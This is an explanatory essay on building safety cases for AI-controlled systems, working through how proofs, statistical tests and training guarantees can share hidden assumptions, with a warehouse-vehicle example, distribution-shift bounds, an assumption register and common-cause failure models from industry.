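# Shared assumptions among proofs, tests and training guarantees in AI safety cases

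## Safety cases and three kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British Ministry of Defence standard *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and specific to a given application and environment. A safety case for driving a lorry on public roads therefore does not cover driving the same lorry in a mine.

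Regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil, railways and military systems. In *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Bishop (2010) contrast safety cases with older regulations, which prescribed the steps a company had to take. A company that took those steps had met its legal duty even if they failed to prevent an accident, whereas safety cases require the company to show that the system is safe. Developers of the most capable AI models have also become interested in the method. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work on a case whose main claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

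A safety case has to support a statement, called the claim, with one or more lines of evidence. A line of evidence, which the literature calls an argument leg, is a body of evidence, such as a test campaign or a proof, together with its reasoning and assumptions. An assumption is something that has to be true for the line to support the claim. For example, brake tests on a dry floor support a claim about stopping distance only if the floor will be dry in use.

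An assessor rarely accepts a claim outright, because the assumptions may be false, the evidence thin or the reasoning mistaken. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) defines confidence as the probability that a particular person, such as a regulator, gives to the claim being true. Doubt is one minus that probability. Both are judgements, so two competent assessors can reach different figures from the same evidence. The same evidence also justifies less confidence in a stricter claim.

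### Failure rate and confidence

Many safety claims include a probability, which is easy to confuse with the assessor's confidence in the claim. A failure rate is how often the system fails in its setting, per task, per hour or per demand, while confidence describes what the assessor has reason to believe about that rate.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives an example from protection systems, which act only when a demand arises. The claim is that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If it handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, the assessor can hold the claim with 99% confidence, provided that the tests represent real demands and that the demands are independent of one another. This is because a system that failed on one demand in 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of handling all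 4,603 without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the assessor needs 6,635 successes to reach the same confidence.

The system did not change during those tests, so its failure rate stayed the same and only the doubt about it fell. Barrett and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster predicts sunshine, and past forecasts of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and it would do so even if the forecast itself were a probability of sunshine.

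Being 90% confident that a machine fails less than once per 1,000 tasks does not mean that it works properly 90% of the time. If the claim is false, the true failure rate could be one in 900 or one in ten, and the confidence figure cannot be used to work out which.

### Proofs, tests and training guarantees

A formal proof establishes by logic that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of required behaviour. It covers every situation that its premises allow, including those that no tester would have thought of. If the premises hold and the proof is correct, the conclusion is certain, so an assessor's doubts are about the premises. One premise is always that the specification captures what the engineers wanted. For a machine that moves among people, the premises also include an environment model, which is a mathematical description or simulator of the world in which the machine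 will act.

Testing means running the system and observing what it does. In statistical testing, testers draw situations at random from an input distribution, also called the operational profile, which gives the probability that each situation will reach the system. A test oracle, which may be a person, a program or a set of expected results, decides whether each run passes or fails. The method requires no knowledge of how the system works, but it is slow. Rushby, in *FM and Argument-based Safety Cases*, puts the practical limit at failure rates of about one in 10,000; demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 114,000 years of testing. However long the testing lasts, its result applies to real use only if the input distribution matches the real one and the oracle judges correctly.

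Training guarantees apply to machine learning, where a training method adjusts a controller's parameters until it performs well on data, instead of engineers writing out its rules. For some methods, a theorem shows that the resulting system will meet a bound or constraint, such as a ceiling on its average rate of unsafe actions, if stated conditions hold. A common condition is that the training data follow the same distribution as the situations the system will meet in use. These guarantees are attractive because safety comes from the way engineers made the system, before anyone inspects the finished product.

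### Why engineers combine them

According to Bloomfield and Littlewood, a second line of evidence can compensate for doubt about an assumption in the first, or for a shortage of evidence. For example, a proof may be flawless but the specification wrong, and extensive testing against the original engineering requirements can reveal the error. If the engineers cannot test for long enough, analysis of the program itself can supply some of the missing confidence. The two lines can support different conclusions. A proof may support the claim that the software has no faults of a certain class, while the tests support only a low failure rate. The proof still adds some support to the weaker claim, because a program with no faults also has a low failure rate.

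The British defence standard Def Stan 00-55 adopted this pairing. A draft appeared in 1989, an interim version in April 1991 and the full standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), in August 1997. Bloomfield and Bishop, whose consultancy Adelard drafted the safety case requirements, describe the 1997 version as the first standard to require a software safety case explicitly. Its main features included proof, statistical testing and multi-legged arguments, on the principle of "belt and braces rather than a wing and a prayer". The standard became obsolete in April 2005, but *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that it remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. A decision to re-issue it followed.

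The SHOLIS project gives an idea of what the pairing achieved. SHOLIS warns a ship's crew when conditions exceed the limits for helicopter operations. King, Hammond and colleagues (2000), in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, believe the project was the first completed to the demanding 1991 version of the standard. The team wrote about 150 proofs concerning the specification and design. A software tool then generated some 9,000 logical conditions for the code to satisfy, and the team proved nearly all of them.

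Proof and testing found different faults. Proofs about the code mostly exposed subtle errors, such as a number growing too large for its storage, that would have arisen only in very unlikely circumstances. Unit tests found faults in two small but critical calculations where the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. The final validation tests often found mistakes in the requirements or in how the specification captured them. A proof that code meets its specification cannot reveal these mistakes, since it takes the specification as given.

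This was a single commercial development, and King and colleagues say it was not a scientific experiment, but it is decent evidence that a proof and a test campaign can miss different errors. The validation tests could catch errors in the specification only because the testers judged results by some other standard. If they had taken every expected result from the specification, a wrong specification would still have led to a correct proof and passing tests. Littlewood and Wright similarly argue that anyone who doubts the specification will probably have to doubt the test oracle as well.

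### Independence and conditional independence

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. Two events are conditionally independent if they are independent once some third fact is known, though they may be dependent while it is unknown.

Two colleagues, Anna and Ben, live in different towns and travel to the office on the same railway line. On a normal day, each is late one time in 20, for personal reasons such as a lost key or a sick child. The line breaks down on one working day in ten, and then each is late nine times in ten, depending on whether they can find a lift. Their latenesses are independent given the state of the line, so a manager who already knows whether the line is running learns nothing about Ben from Anna being late.

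A manager who has not checked the trains can learn a lot about whether Ben will be late from whether Anna is late. Ben is late on 13.5% of days over the whole year, but on about 62% of the days when Anna is late, because her lateness is a sign that the trains have failed. If the manager multiplies 13.5% by 13.5%, they will expect both to be late on fewer than 2% of days, but the true figure is just over 8%.

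Littlewood and Wright insist on two points that people often miss. First, the third fact has to be known exactly. If the manager has heard only that there was "some trouble" on the line, Anna's absence is still evidence about how bad the trouble was, and therefore about Ben. Second, the third fact need not be observable in practice, because the definition concerns what would follow if one knew it. In a safety case, the third fact is typically one that nobody can observe, such as whether a specification is correct.

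### The warehouse vehicle

Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work. A learned controller steers and brakes it. Each delivery is one task, and a dangerous failure is a task in which the vehicle hits someone, or would have hit them if they had not jumped clear. The safety case's claim is that the vehicle will have fewer than one dangerous failure per 1,000 tasks in this warehouse.

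The developers use a traffic simulator, which generates the movements of workers and forklift trucks, in three ways. It supplies the environment model for a proof that the controller brakes in time for anything the simulated traffic can do. It generates the situations for a long series of tests, which the vehicle completes without a dangerous failure. It also produced the data from which the controller learned to drive, and the learning method has a training guarantee that limits the rate of dangerous failures on tasks like those in the data.

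This case is weaker than it looks if the proof, tests and training all share a false assumption about how workers move, even though three teams may have done the work with different tools and mathematics. Suppose that workers in the simulator always walk, but in the real warehouse somebody runs across an aisle at the end of a shift. The proof does not cover a running person, the tests never included one, and the controller never encountered one in training. More testing of the same kind would not help, because even four million runs would not include a running worker. About 4,600 clean runs are enough to support a claim of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence, but only if the simulated traffic is realistic.

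All three lines of evidence depend on the assumption that the simulator represents the warehouse's traffic well enough. This is a shared assumption, a proposition that must be true for two or more lines of evidence to support the claim.

Now suppose an assessor considers each line by itself, allows for everything that might be wrong with it, the simulator included, and arrives each time at 90% confidence in the claim. Each line leaves 10% doubt. It is tempting to multiply:

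0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

By this reckoning only 0.1% doubt remains, and three middling lines of evidence have become 99.9% confidence. (That the result matches the one in 1,000 in the claim is a coincidence. One number is a doubt and the other a failure rate.)

Bloomfield and Littlewood use this kind of multiplication to define independent arguments. Under their definition, two independent arguments that each give 90% confidence in a claim would together give 99%. They think real arguments are unlikely to behave this way. Littlewood and Wright also urge scepticism towards anyone who claims 99% confidence based on two arguments that each give 90%.

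The multiplication assumes that the claim can be false only if all three lines of evidence fail, and that they fail for unrelated reasons, as when Anna loses her key on the morning that Ben's child falls ill. But all three lines depend on the same simulator, and one error in it could defeat them all, so a railway breakdown is a better comparison. If all of the 10% doubt about each line were doubt about the simulator, the second and third lines would add nothing, and the combined doubt would still be 10%, a hundred times what the multiplication gives. An assessor can't determine from the three 90% figures alone which answer is nearer the truth, or how much confidence the three lines support together.

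## Writing down what proofs, tests and training guarantees assume

To find out how much of the doubt about several lines of evidence is shared, an assessor has to write down what each line assumes. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers usually state such assumptions informally. They propose contracts for the safety layers around an AI agent, under which a layer guarantees a property G with probability p if the environment satisfies an assumption A.

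The same form suits a safety case. The value of p is 1 for a proof and slightly lower for tests and most training guarantees. If A is false, the contract guarantees nothing, so a safety case that gives G and p without A leaves out the part most likely to be wrong.

### What a proof assumes

A proof about a controller has the form

C ∥ E ⊨ S

C is a mathematical description of the controller, E is the environment model and S is the specification. ∥ means that the controller and the environment run together, and ⊨ means that every possible run satisfies the specification. In the warehouse, the proof shows that the controller stops the vehicle in time however the simulated workers and forklifts move.

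The safety claim is about a real vehicle among real people, so the assessor needs four more statements to get there from the proof:

- Everything that real workers and forklifts do is something that E allows.
- The real vehicle, with its sensors, brakes and installed software, behaves as C describes.
- A vehicle that satisfies S does not cause dangerous failures.
- The software that checked the proof works correctly.

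An environment model can be too broad without making the proof unsound. If E lets workers move in any direction at up to eight metres per second, it includes people who walk, run or stand still, but the vehicle may have to move very slowly to satisfy the specification. A model that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds. For example, a mistake in E might rule out workers entering the aisles at all. Any controller, even one that never brakes, would then satisfy a specification about workers in aisles. Logicians call such a proof vacuous, but the proof checker would accept it because the logic is correct.

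### Bugs in formally verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) investigated which of these statements fail in practice. It covered IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, each with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code and specifications, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the systems with a tool that disrupted their environment, for example by duplicating network messages or interrupting a write to disk.

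They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client program could never fail |
| Tools used to run the proof checker | 3 | An IronFleet tool could report success when the prover had crashed |
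| The protocols, which are the rules by which the computers coordinate | 0 | |

A proof can miss a bug when it rests on a false assumption about the environment, as one of Chapar's bugs shows. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When the network duplicated an old update, a server applied it again and could overwrite newer data.

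IronFleet's code prevented a server from carrying out the same request twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the feature. Even so, someone who built an application on IronFleet might reasonably have expected the proof to cover the feature.

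The fault in IronFleet's verification tool was more alarming. If the prover crashed, the tool could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet shipped with incompatible software libraries that made the prover crash.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems elsewhere, such as in the operating system. The results still support the use of proof. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs, specifically including protocol bugs, and found no protocol bugs. In a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because those systems are much larger and have many more users. But they give a good explanation for the lack of protocol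 bugs, which is that a mistake in proved code survives only if the specification or the checker has a matching mistake.

Most of the bugs lay in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the proved part, and all of them came from mistaken assumptions. Testing exposed many of them because the testers deliberately broke the assumptions. If they had used a simulated network that never duplicated a message, Chapar would have passed, and the tests would have seemed to confirm the proof. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for these edges that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

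### What cheaper proofs leave unchanged

Until recently, a large software proof took experts years, so few projects could undertake one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each existing fuzz test into a mathematical property: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into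 a library, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks.

These proofs cover every possible input up to the size limit, while a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET says the proofs run to about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq checks every step.

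The proofs have several limits, which an assessor would need to copy into the safety case:

- They cover the chosen entry points, so other parts of a library may still contain bugs.
- They treat each program as single-threaded, meaning that it does one thing at a time, and as a self-contained file that loads no other code while running.
- They assume a fixed amount of memory, a model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor, a type that few phones or desktop computers use.
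- They do not cover hardware that malfunctions.
- Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof applies to the repaired version, which users may not have installed.

The proofs also share assumptions with the fuzz tests they came from, since both use the same entry points and the same definition of failure. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing can pass both. A safety case could cite the fuzzing and the proof as two lines of evidence, but the proof would add nothing about wrong answers or untested entry points.

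Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging service Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The checker guarantees that the proofs are correct given those 26,000 lines, but people still have to judge whether the lines themselves are right. An error in them could make the result irrelevant to Signal's users.

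According to Keles, proofs about compiled code remove the assumption that the compiler translated the program correctly, but they still depend on the definitions, the models of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the property proved and listing what the proof assumes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for the company Runtime Verification, similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult work has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

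This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to machines that move among people. Engineers can describe a processor's behaviour almost completely, but they have no comparable description of how warehouse workers behave. If an AI system proved the braking property overnight, the proof would still depend on nobody running. Faster proofs do allow the team to try again with a broader environment model, which was often impractical when each attempt took months.

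### What failure-free tests assume

Statistical testing has a different logical form: from n passes on independently drawn tasks, the testers infer that the failure rate is probably low.

To put a number on "probably", the assessor needs a prior, which is a view about the failure rate before testing. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the true rate is p, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Long runs of passes are therefore much more likely when p is small, and combining this with the uniform prior gives

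confidence that p is below b = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹

where b is the limit in the claim. For a limit of one in 1,000, 4,602 passes give 99% confidence:

1 − 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.99

The earlier figure of 4,603 came from a calculation without a prior. The difference of one pass does not matter in practice, but the choice of prior can. A uniform prior gives the claim only a 0.1% chance of being true before testing, so nearly all the confidence comes from the tests. An assessor with good reason to expect a low failure rate could reach 99% confidence with fewer passes. The number of passes needed grows in proportion to the strictness of the claim, so a limit of one in 10,000 needs about 46,000.

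The requirement that test tasks follow the same distribution as real ones is hard to meet. Littlewood and Wright simplify their mathematical model by assuming that test inputs perfectly represent real use, an assumption they call unrealistic.

The tasks must also be independent. If a programming error makes the simulator produce the same 100 traffic patterns repeatedly, 4,602 runs provide roughly as much information as 100. This problem is harder for AI agents that carry out long tasks, because each step depends on earlier ones. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating failure rates from records of such tasks as an open problem.

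If the oracle overlooks half of all dangerous failures at random, the limit that the tests support roughly doubles, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. But if it always overlooks one kind of failure, such as a pallet trapping someone's foot, the tests provide no limit on how often that kind occurs.

Finally, the system must stay the same. If the vehicle fails on run 3,000 and the developers retrain it, they have a new controller with no test record. They cannot add its first 1,602 passes to the old controller's.

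Many tests of AI models do not fit this form. People who try to provoke harmful answers choose each input based on the response to the last one. This often finds faults better than random sampling does. But if they find none, the formula cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they did not draw their inputs from real use.

### What training guarantees assume

One family of training guarantees, called generalisation bounds, limits how much worse a system can do on new tasks than on its training tasks. A simple example applies when a training method chooses one controller from a fixed list of H candidates. Suppose the chosen controller has no dangerous failures on n independently drawn training tasks. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its failure rate on new tasks from the same distribution is at most

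(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / n

where ln is the natural logarithm. The small number δ covers the risk that the training tasks happened to be unusually easy. The term ln H is the price of using the same tasks to choose the controller and to judge it: among many candidates, a poor one may succeed by luck.

With a single candidate and δ = 0.01, a limit of one in 1,000 requires about 4,605 tasks, nearly the same as for testing, because training with only one candidate amounts to testing it. With a million candidates, the number rises to about 18,400. Even a fairly small modern neural network, with a million parameters stored in 32 bits each, has so many possible settings that the formula gives about 22 billion tasks. Mathematicians have found bounds that need less data, but these bounds usually still depend on the assumption that training tasks and real tasks follow the same distribution.

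A generalisation bound therefore relies on much the same things as a test: representative tasks, independent draws and a correct count of failures.

Another family of guarantees comes from safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Some safe versions also limit the average of an unwanted quantity, such as the number of near collisions per task. Where a theorem supports the limit, it applies to the average over the training environment. A low average can also hide a high rate of failure in a rare situation.

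Other methods use a shield, a component that checks each action before the vehicle takes it. The shield uses a model to predict whether the action could lead to an unsafe state and, if so, replaces it. The guarantee has the same form as a proof, C ∥ E ⊨ S, with the shield as part of C. It holds only if the model correctly predicts how the world responds. Bensalem and colleagues say that agents built on language models act in environments where this condition fails. They also argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways such an agent might go wrong.

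A training guarantee may depend on the training distribution, as a test depends on its input distribution, or on modelled dynamics, as a proof does. Some depend on both. Calling something a training guarantee therefore does not make it a separate kind of support from proofs and tests.

To make language models helpful and harmless, AI companies commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. No theorem gives a limit on how often the resulting model will misbehave in use. The evidence for the method comes from tests, in which models trained this way misbehave less.

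An assessor should therefore list alignment training of this kind with the tests and record the same assumptions for it as for a test. A safety case that cites the training and the trained model's good test results as separate evidence may count the same results twice. Experience with earlier models can add evidence, but only if the new model resembles them in the relevant ways, and the assessor should write down that assumption too.

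### How one distribution shift affects several lines

Suppose P is the distribution of tasks in the simulator and Q is the distribution in the real warehouse. A standard measure of the difference between them is the total variation distance. For any set of tasks, one can compare the probability of that set under P with its probability under Q. The total variation distance is the largest such difference:

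TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets of tasks A

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The tasks on which the vehicle fails are one of these sets, so their probability cannot differ by more than the distance. This gives

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in the simulator + TV(P, Q)

If the failure rate is limited to 0.001 in the simulator and the distance between the two distributions is only 0.01, the failure rate in use may still reach 0.011, which is 11 times the claimed limit.

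In the warehouse, this could happen if 1% of real tasks involve a running worker and the other 99% are just like those in the simulator. If the vehicle fails whenever a worker runs, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or just under 0.011. If it fails with only one runner in ten, that figure drops to about 0.002. The formula gives an upper limit but does not predict how far below it the true rate will be.

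The same 1% of tasks weakens all three lines of evidence. The limit from the tests rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, and so does a training guarantee of 0.001. The proof ruled out dangerous failures for every movement that the simulator allows, but it does not cover running, so the limit it supports rises from zero to 0.01. An assessor comparing the three results would find that they agree closely, even though all three would be wrong about the same tasks.

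Other shifts don't affect the proof. If forklift traffic doubles before Christmas but the drivers move as they did before, the tests and the training guarantee become weaker evidence, because they depend on how often each situation arises. The proof covers every situation in the model, however common, so it can compensate for doubt about frequencies but not for doubt about what the simulator leaves out.

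The formula also shows how accurate a simulator needs to be. If about 9,200 clean runs support a limit of 0.0005, the claim of one in 1,000 holds only if the distance is also below 0.0005. That means fewer than one real task in 2,000 can involve something the simulator never produces. To be 99% confident of even that, the team would have to observe about 9,200 real tasks and see nothing new, which is about as many as the simulated runs and usually much slower.

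If people choose inputs to cause a failure, as some users of AI models do, the distance can be close to 1, and the formula then gives no useful limit.

### An assumption register for the warehouse

An assumption register is a table of everything that must be true for the lines of evidence to hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. Its contracts record conditions such as sensor quality, permitted delays and the operating domain (the situations in which the safety claim is meant to hold). Developers would update the contracts whenever the model, its training data or the domain changes.

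Zheng and colleagues also want testing, verification and monitoring to use one explicit model of the world. This would make assumptions easier to find, but errors in the model could affect all three. They acknowledge that perception errors and unfamiliar conditions can corrupt the model, and warn against treating it as beyond question.

To fill in a register of assumptions, the team can imagine that the vehicle injures somebody next week, even though the proof, the test results and the training guarantee are all genuine. Each explanation of how this could happen points to an assumption. The team should word each assumption specifically enough that evidence could refute it. For example, one video recording could refute "No worker moves faster than two metres per second", but "The simulator is adequate" is too vague to check.

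A register for the warehouse vehicle, with invented but typical entries, might look like this:

| Assumption | Lines that use it | Support for it | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No worker moves faster than two metres per second | Proof, tests, training | Two weeks of video, none of it from shift changes | A camera records somebody running |
| 2. Each traffic situation is about as common in the simulator as in the warehouse | Tests, training | Traffic counts from one month | Later counts differ from the simulated ones |
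| 3. The real vehicle brakes at least as well as the simulated one | Proof, tests, training | Brake tests with full pallets on a dry floor | The weekly brake check shows a longer stopping distance |
| 4. The sensors detect every person within 15 metres | Proof, tests, training | The manufacturer's data; no trials with people partly hidden by shelves | The log of a near miss shows no detection |
| 5. A vehicle that stays half a metre from people causes no dangerous failures | Proof, tests, training | A review by two safety engineers | Somebody has to jump clear although the vehicle kept its distance |
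| 6. The test runs are independent | Tests | A separate random seed for each run | Two runs contain identical traffic |
| 7. The training tasks are independent and meet the theorem's other conditions | Training | A code review by one engineer | The training log contains repeated or hand-picked tasks |
| 8. The proof checker rejects unsafe controllers | Proof | It rejected 20 controllers with deliberate faults | It accepts a controller with a known fault |
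| 9. The installed controller is the one that the team trained, proved safe and tested | Proof, tests, training | A comparison of the software files at installation | The files differ after an update |
| 10. The warehouse keeps its layout, floor surface and working hours | Proof, tests, training | A site survey in March | The managers add shelves or a night shift |

Assumption 5 appears under all three lines because the developers used the same half-metre rule as the specification, the test oracle and the definition of failure in training. A team that asked only about the simulator would have missed it.

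Six of the ten assumptions affect every line, and a seventh affects two. The register shows what to check next. For example, an hour of filming at the end of a shift might refute assumption 1. The operators can also use the last column to decide what to monitor once the vehicle is in use. The register does not give the assumptions' probabilities or show which combinations of errors would defeat the whole case. Fault trees and dependency matrices are designed for that.

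## Finding shared assumptions with common-cause failure analysis

Nuclear and process engineers have long had a similar problem with equipment. A plant may have two valves on one pipe so that the second can close it if the first sticks, but the second valve adds little protection if the same dirt jams both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several components fail. Their method for finding such failures, common-cause failure analysis, also works for safety cases, but only partly.

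*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) describes a fire at an oil and gas facility during which several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. All of them drew power from one recently overhauled hydraulic unit, which probably still had air in its lines. Someone who examined each valve separately might have found nothing wrong.

### Root causes and coupling factors

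A root cause is the most basic reason for a failure, and correcting it prevents the failure from recurring. A coupling factor is a condition that lets one root cause affect several components. In the fire, the root cause was probably the air in the lines, and the coupling factor was the shared hydraulic unit. Other coupling factors include a shared design, location, maintenance procedure or technician.

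A coupling factor causes failures only when there is also a root cause. If one technician calibrates every level sensor on a tank, this causes no problem as long as the technician does it correctly. Engineers can therefore reduce the risk by training the technician or by having different people calibrate different sensors.

Hauge and colleagues found that workers often replaced a failed detector with a similar type, or cleaned and lubricated a stuck valve, without finding out why the equipment had failed.

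An analysis usually has four steps:

1. Analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Below an AND gate, every event has to happen. Below an OR gate, one is enough.
2. They screen the components for groups that one cause could plausibly reach. A report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes its definition of these groups from the agency's guide NUREG/CR-5485: the components are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. To save effort, analysts can first give every group a deliberately high probability of failing together, then drop the groups that barely affect the result.
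3. They add an explicit common-cause event to the tree for each remaining group. Two valves then fail to close the pipe if both fail separately OR if a common cause disables both.
4. They estimate the probabilities and calculate which events contribute most to the unwanted one.

If analysts leave a group out during screening, the system looks safer than it is. But the NRC report also warns that uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failures, which could distort decisions about risk.

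If analysts know about a shared component, they should include it in the calculations by name. Hauge and colleagues say that a shared hydraulic unit, for example, should ideally appear as a separate source of failure. The general common-cause event then covers only causes that nobody can list individually.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on common-cause failures is the beta-factor model. It applies to channels, which are components or groups of components that can each perform the same safety function. A fraction β of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables all the channels, and the rest happen independently. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then

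probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

If the channels were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Sharing a tenth of the failures makes a double failure nearly 11 times as likely, and these shared failures account for more than 90% of the total probability.

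A third channel of the same kind would hardly help, because it would reduce the independent part from 0.000081 to less than 0.000001 but leave the shared 0.001 unchanged. If engineers instead made each channel ten times as reliable and β stayed the same, a double failure would become only about ten times rarer, compared with 100 times rarer if the channels were independent.

### Where beta values come from

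Ideally, β comes from records of failures. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations with the people who worked there. They looked for dangerous failures that no automatic check had detected, and counted how many had a cause in common with another failure at about the same time. Some of their results were:

| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Failures in common-cause events | Suggested β | β in the 2013 industry handbook |
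|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Process sensors (level, pressure, temperature and flow) | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

The suggested values are lower than the raw shares, presumably because β describes a redundant pair. A cause can affect a few valves on an installation without disabling both valves in any one pair.

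For all seven types of equipment in the study, the suggested β was at least twice the handbook value. Earlier values came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear industry figures, so experts had probably overestimated how independent failures were. The new values are also uncertain, because some installations had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment while others had a disproportionate share.

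Engineers who have no records for their own plant can estimate β with a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method for quantifying common-cause hardware failures in an annex to part 6 (IEC, 2010), and the previous edition also had tables for estimating β (IEC, 2000). The analyst answers questions about how well the design separates the channels, and the score from the answers corresponds to a value of β. *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, a checklist for equipment with programmable electronics, includes questions about separate cables and circuit boards. Another question is whether diverse channels came from "separate requirements from separate people with no communication between them", which also applies to a proof and a test campaign.

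Other models relax the assumption that a shared cause always disables the whole group. The multiple Greek letter model adds a number γ, the probability that a cause which has disabled two components also disables a third. With p = 0.01, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a common cause disables all three components with probability

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

which is half what the beta-factor model gives. The alpha-factor model instead uses the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, which analysts can estimate directly from event records.

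These numbers measure how often components fail together but don't explain why. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a version that includes the causes of failure in the calculation. For lines of evidence in a safety case, the causes are more useful than the frequencies, because an assessor who knows that two lines share a simulator can check the simulator.

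### Three sensors on a slippery road

A common cause can also be a condition in the world that affects components with nothing obvious in common. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first eyes-off driving system, which works in motorway traffic jams. One example, with illustrative numbers, is a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the sensors detect the person.

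In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Werling and colleagues turn these counts into estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. They then assume that the misses are independent, since the sensors work on different physical principles. The probability that at least two sensors miss is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, the developers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The design and the assumption of independence together reduce the testing by 99%. Werling and colleagues call this a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance.

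This example shows why the framework needs that step. A miss here means that the sensor does not detect the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car needs a longer distance to stop on a slippery road, so a detection that would have been early enough on a dry road comes too late, whichever sensor makes it.

Suppose that one encounter in 200 happens on a slippery road, and that each sensor is then too late one time in ten, independently of the others. Two or more sensors are too late in 2.8% of these encounters:

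3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If each sensor's overall miss rate stays the same, the probability that the car fails to stop in time rises to about 0.00015, 13 times the original estimate. The test results would show little sign of this increase, because only about five of the 1,000 encounters would be on a slippery road, and each sensor would be late in an average of 0.5 of those five.

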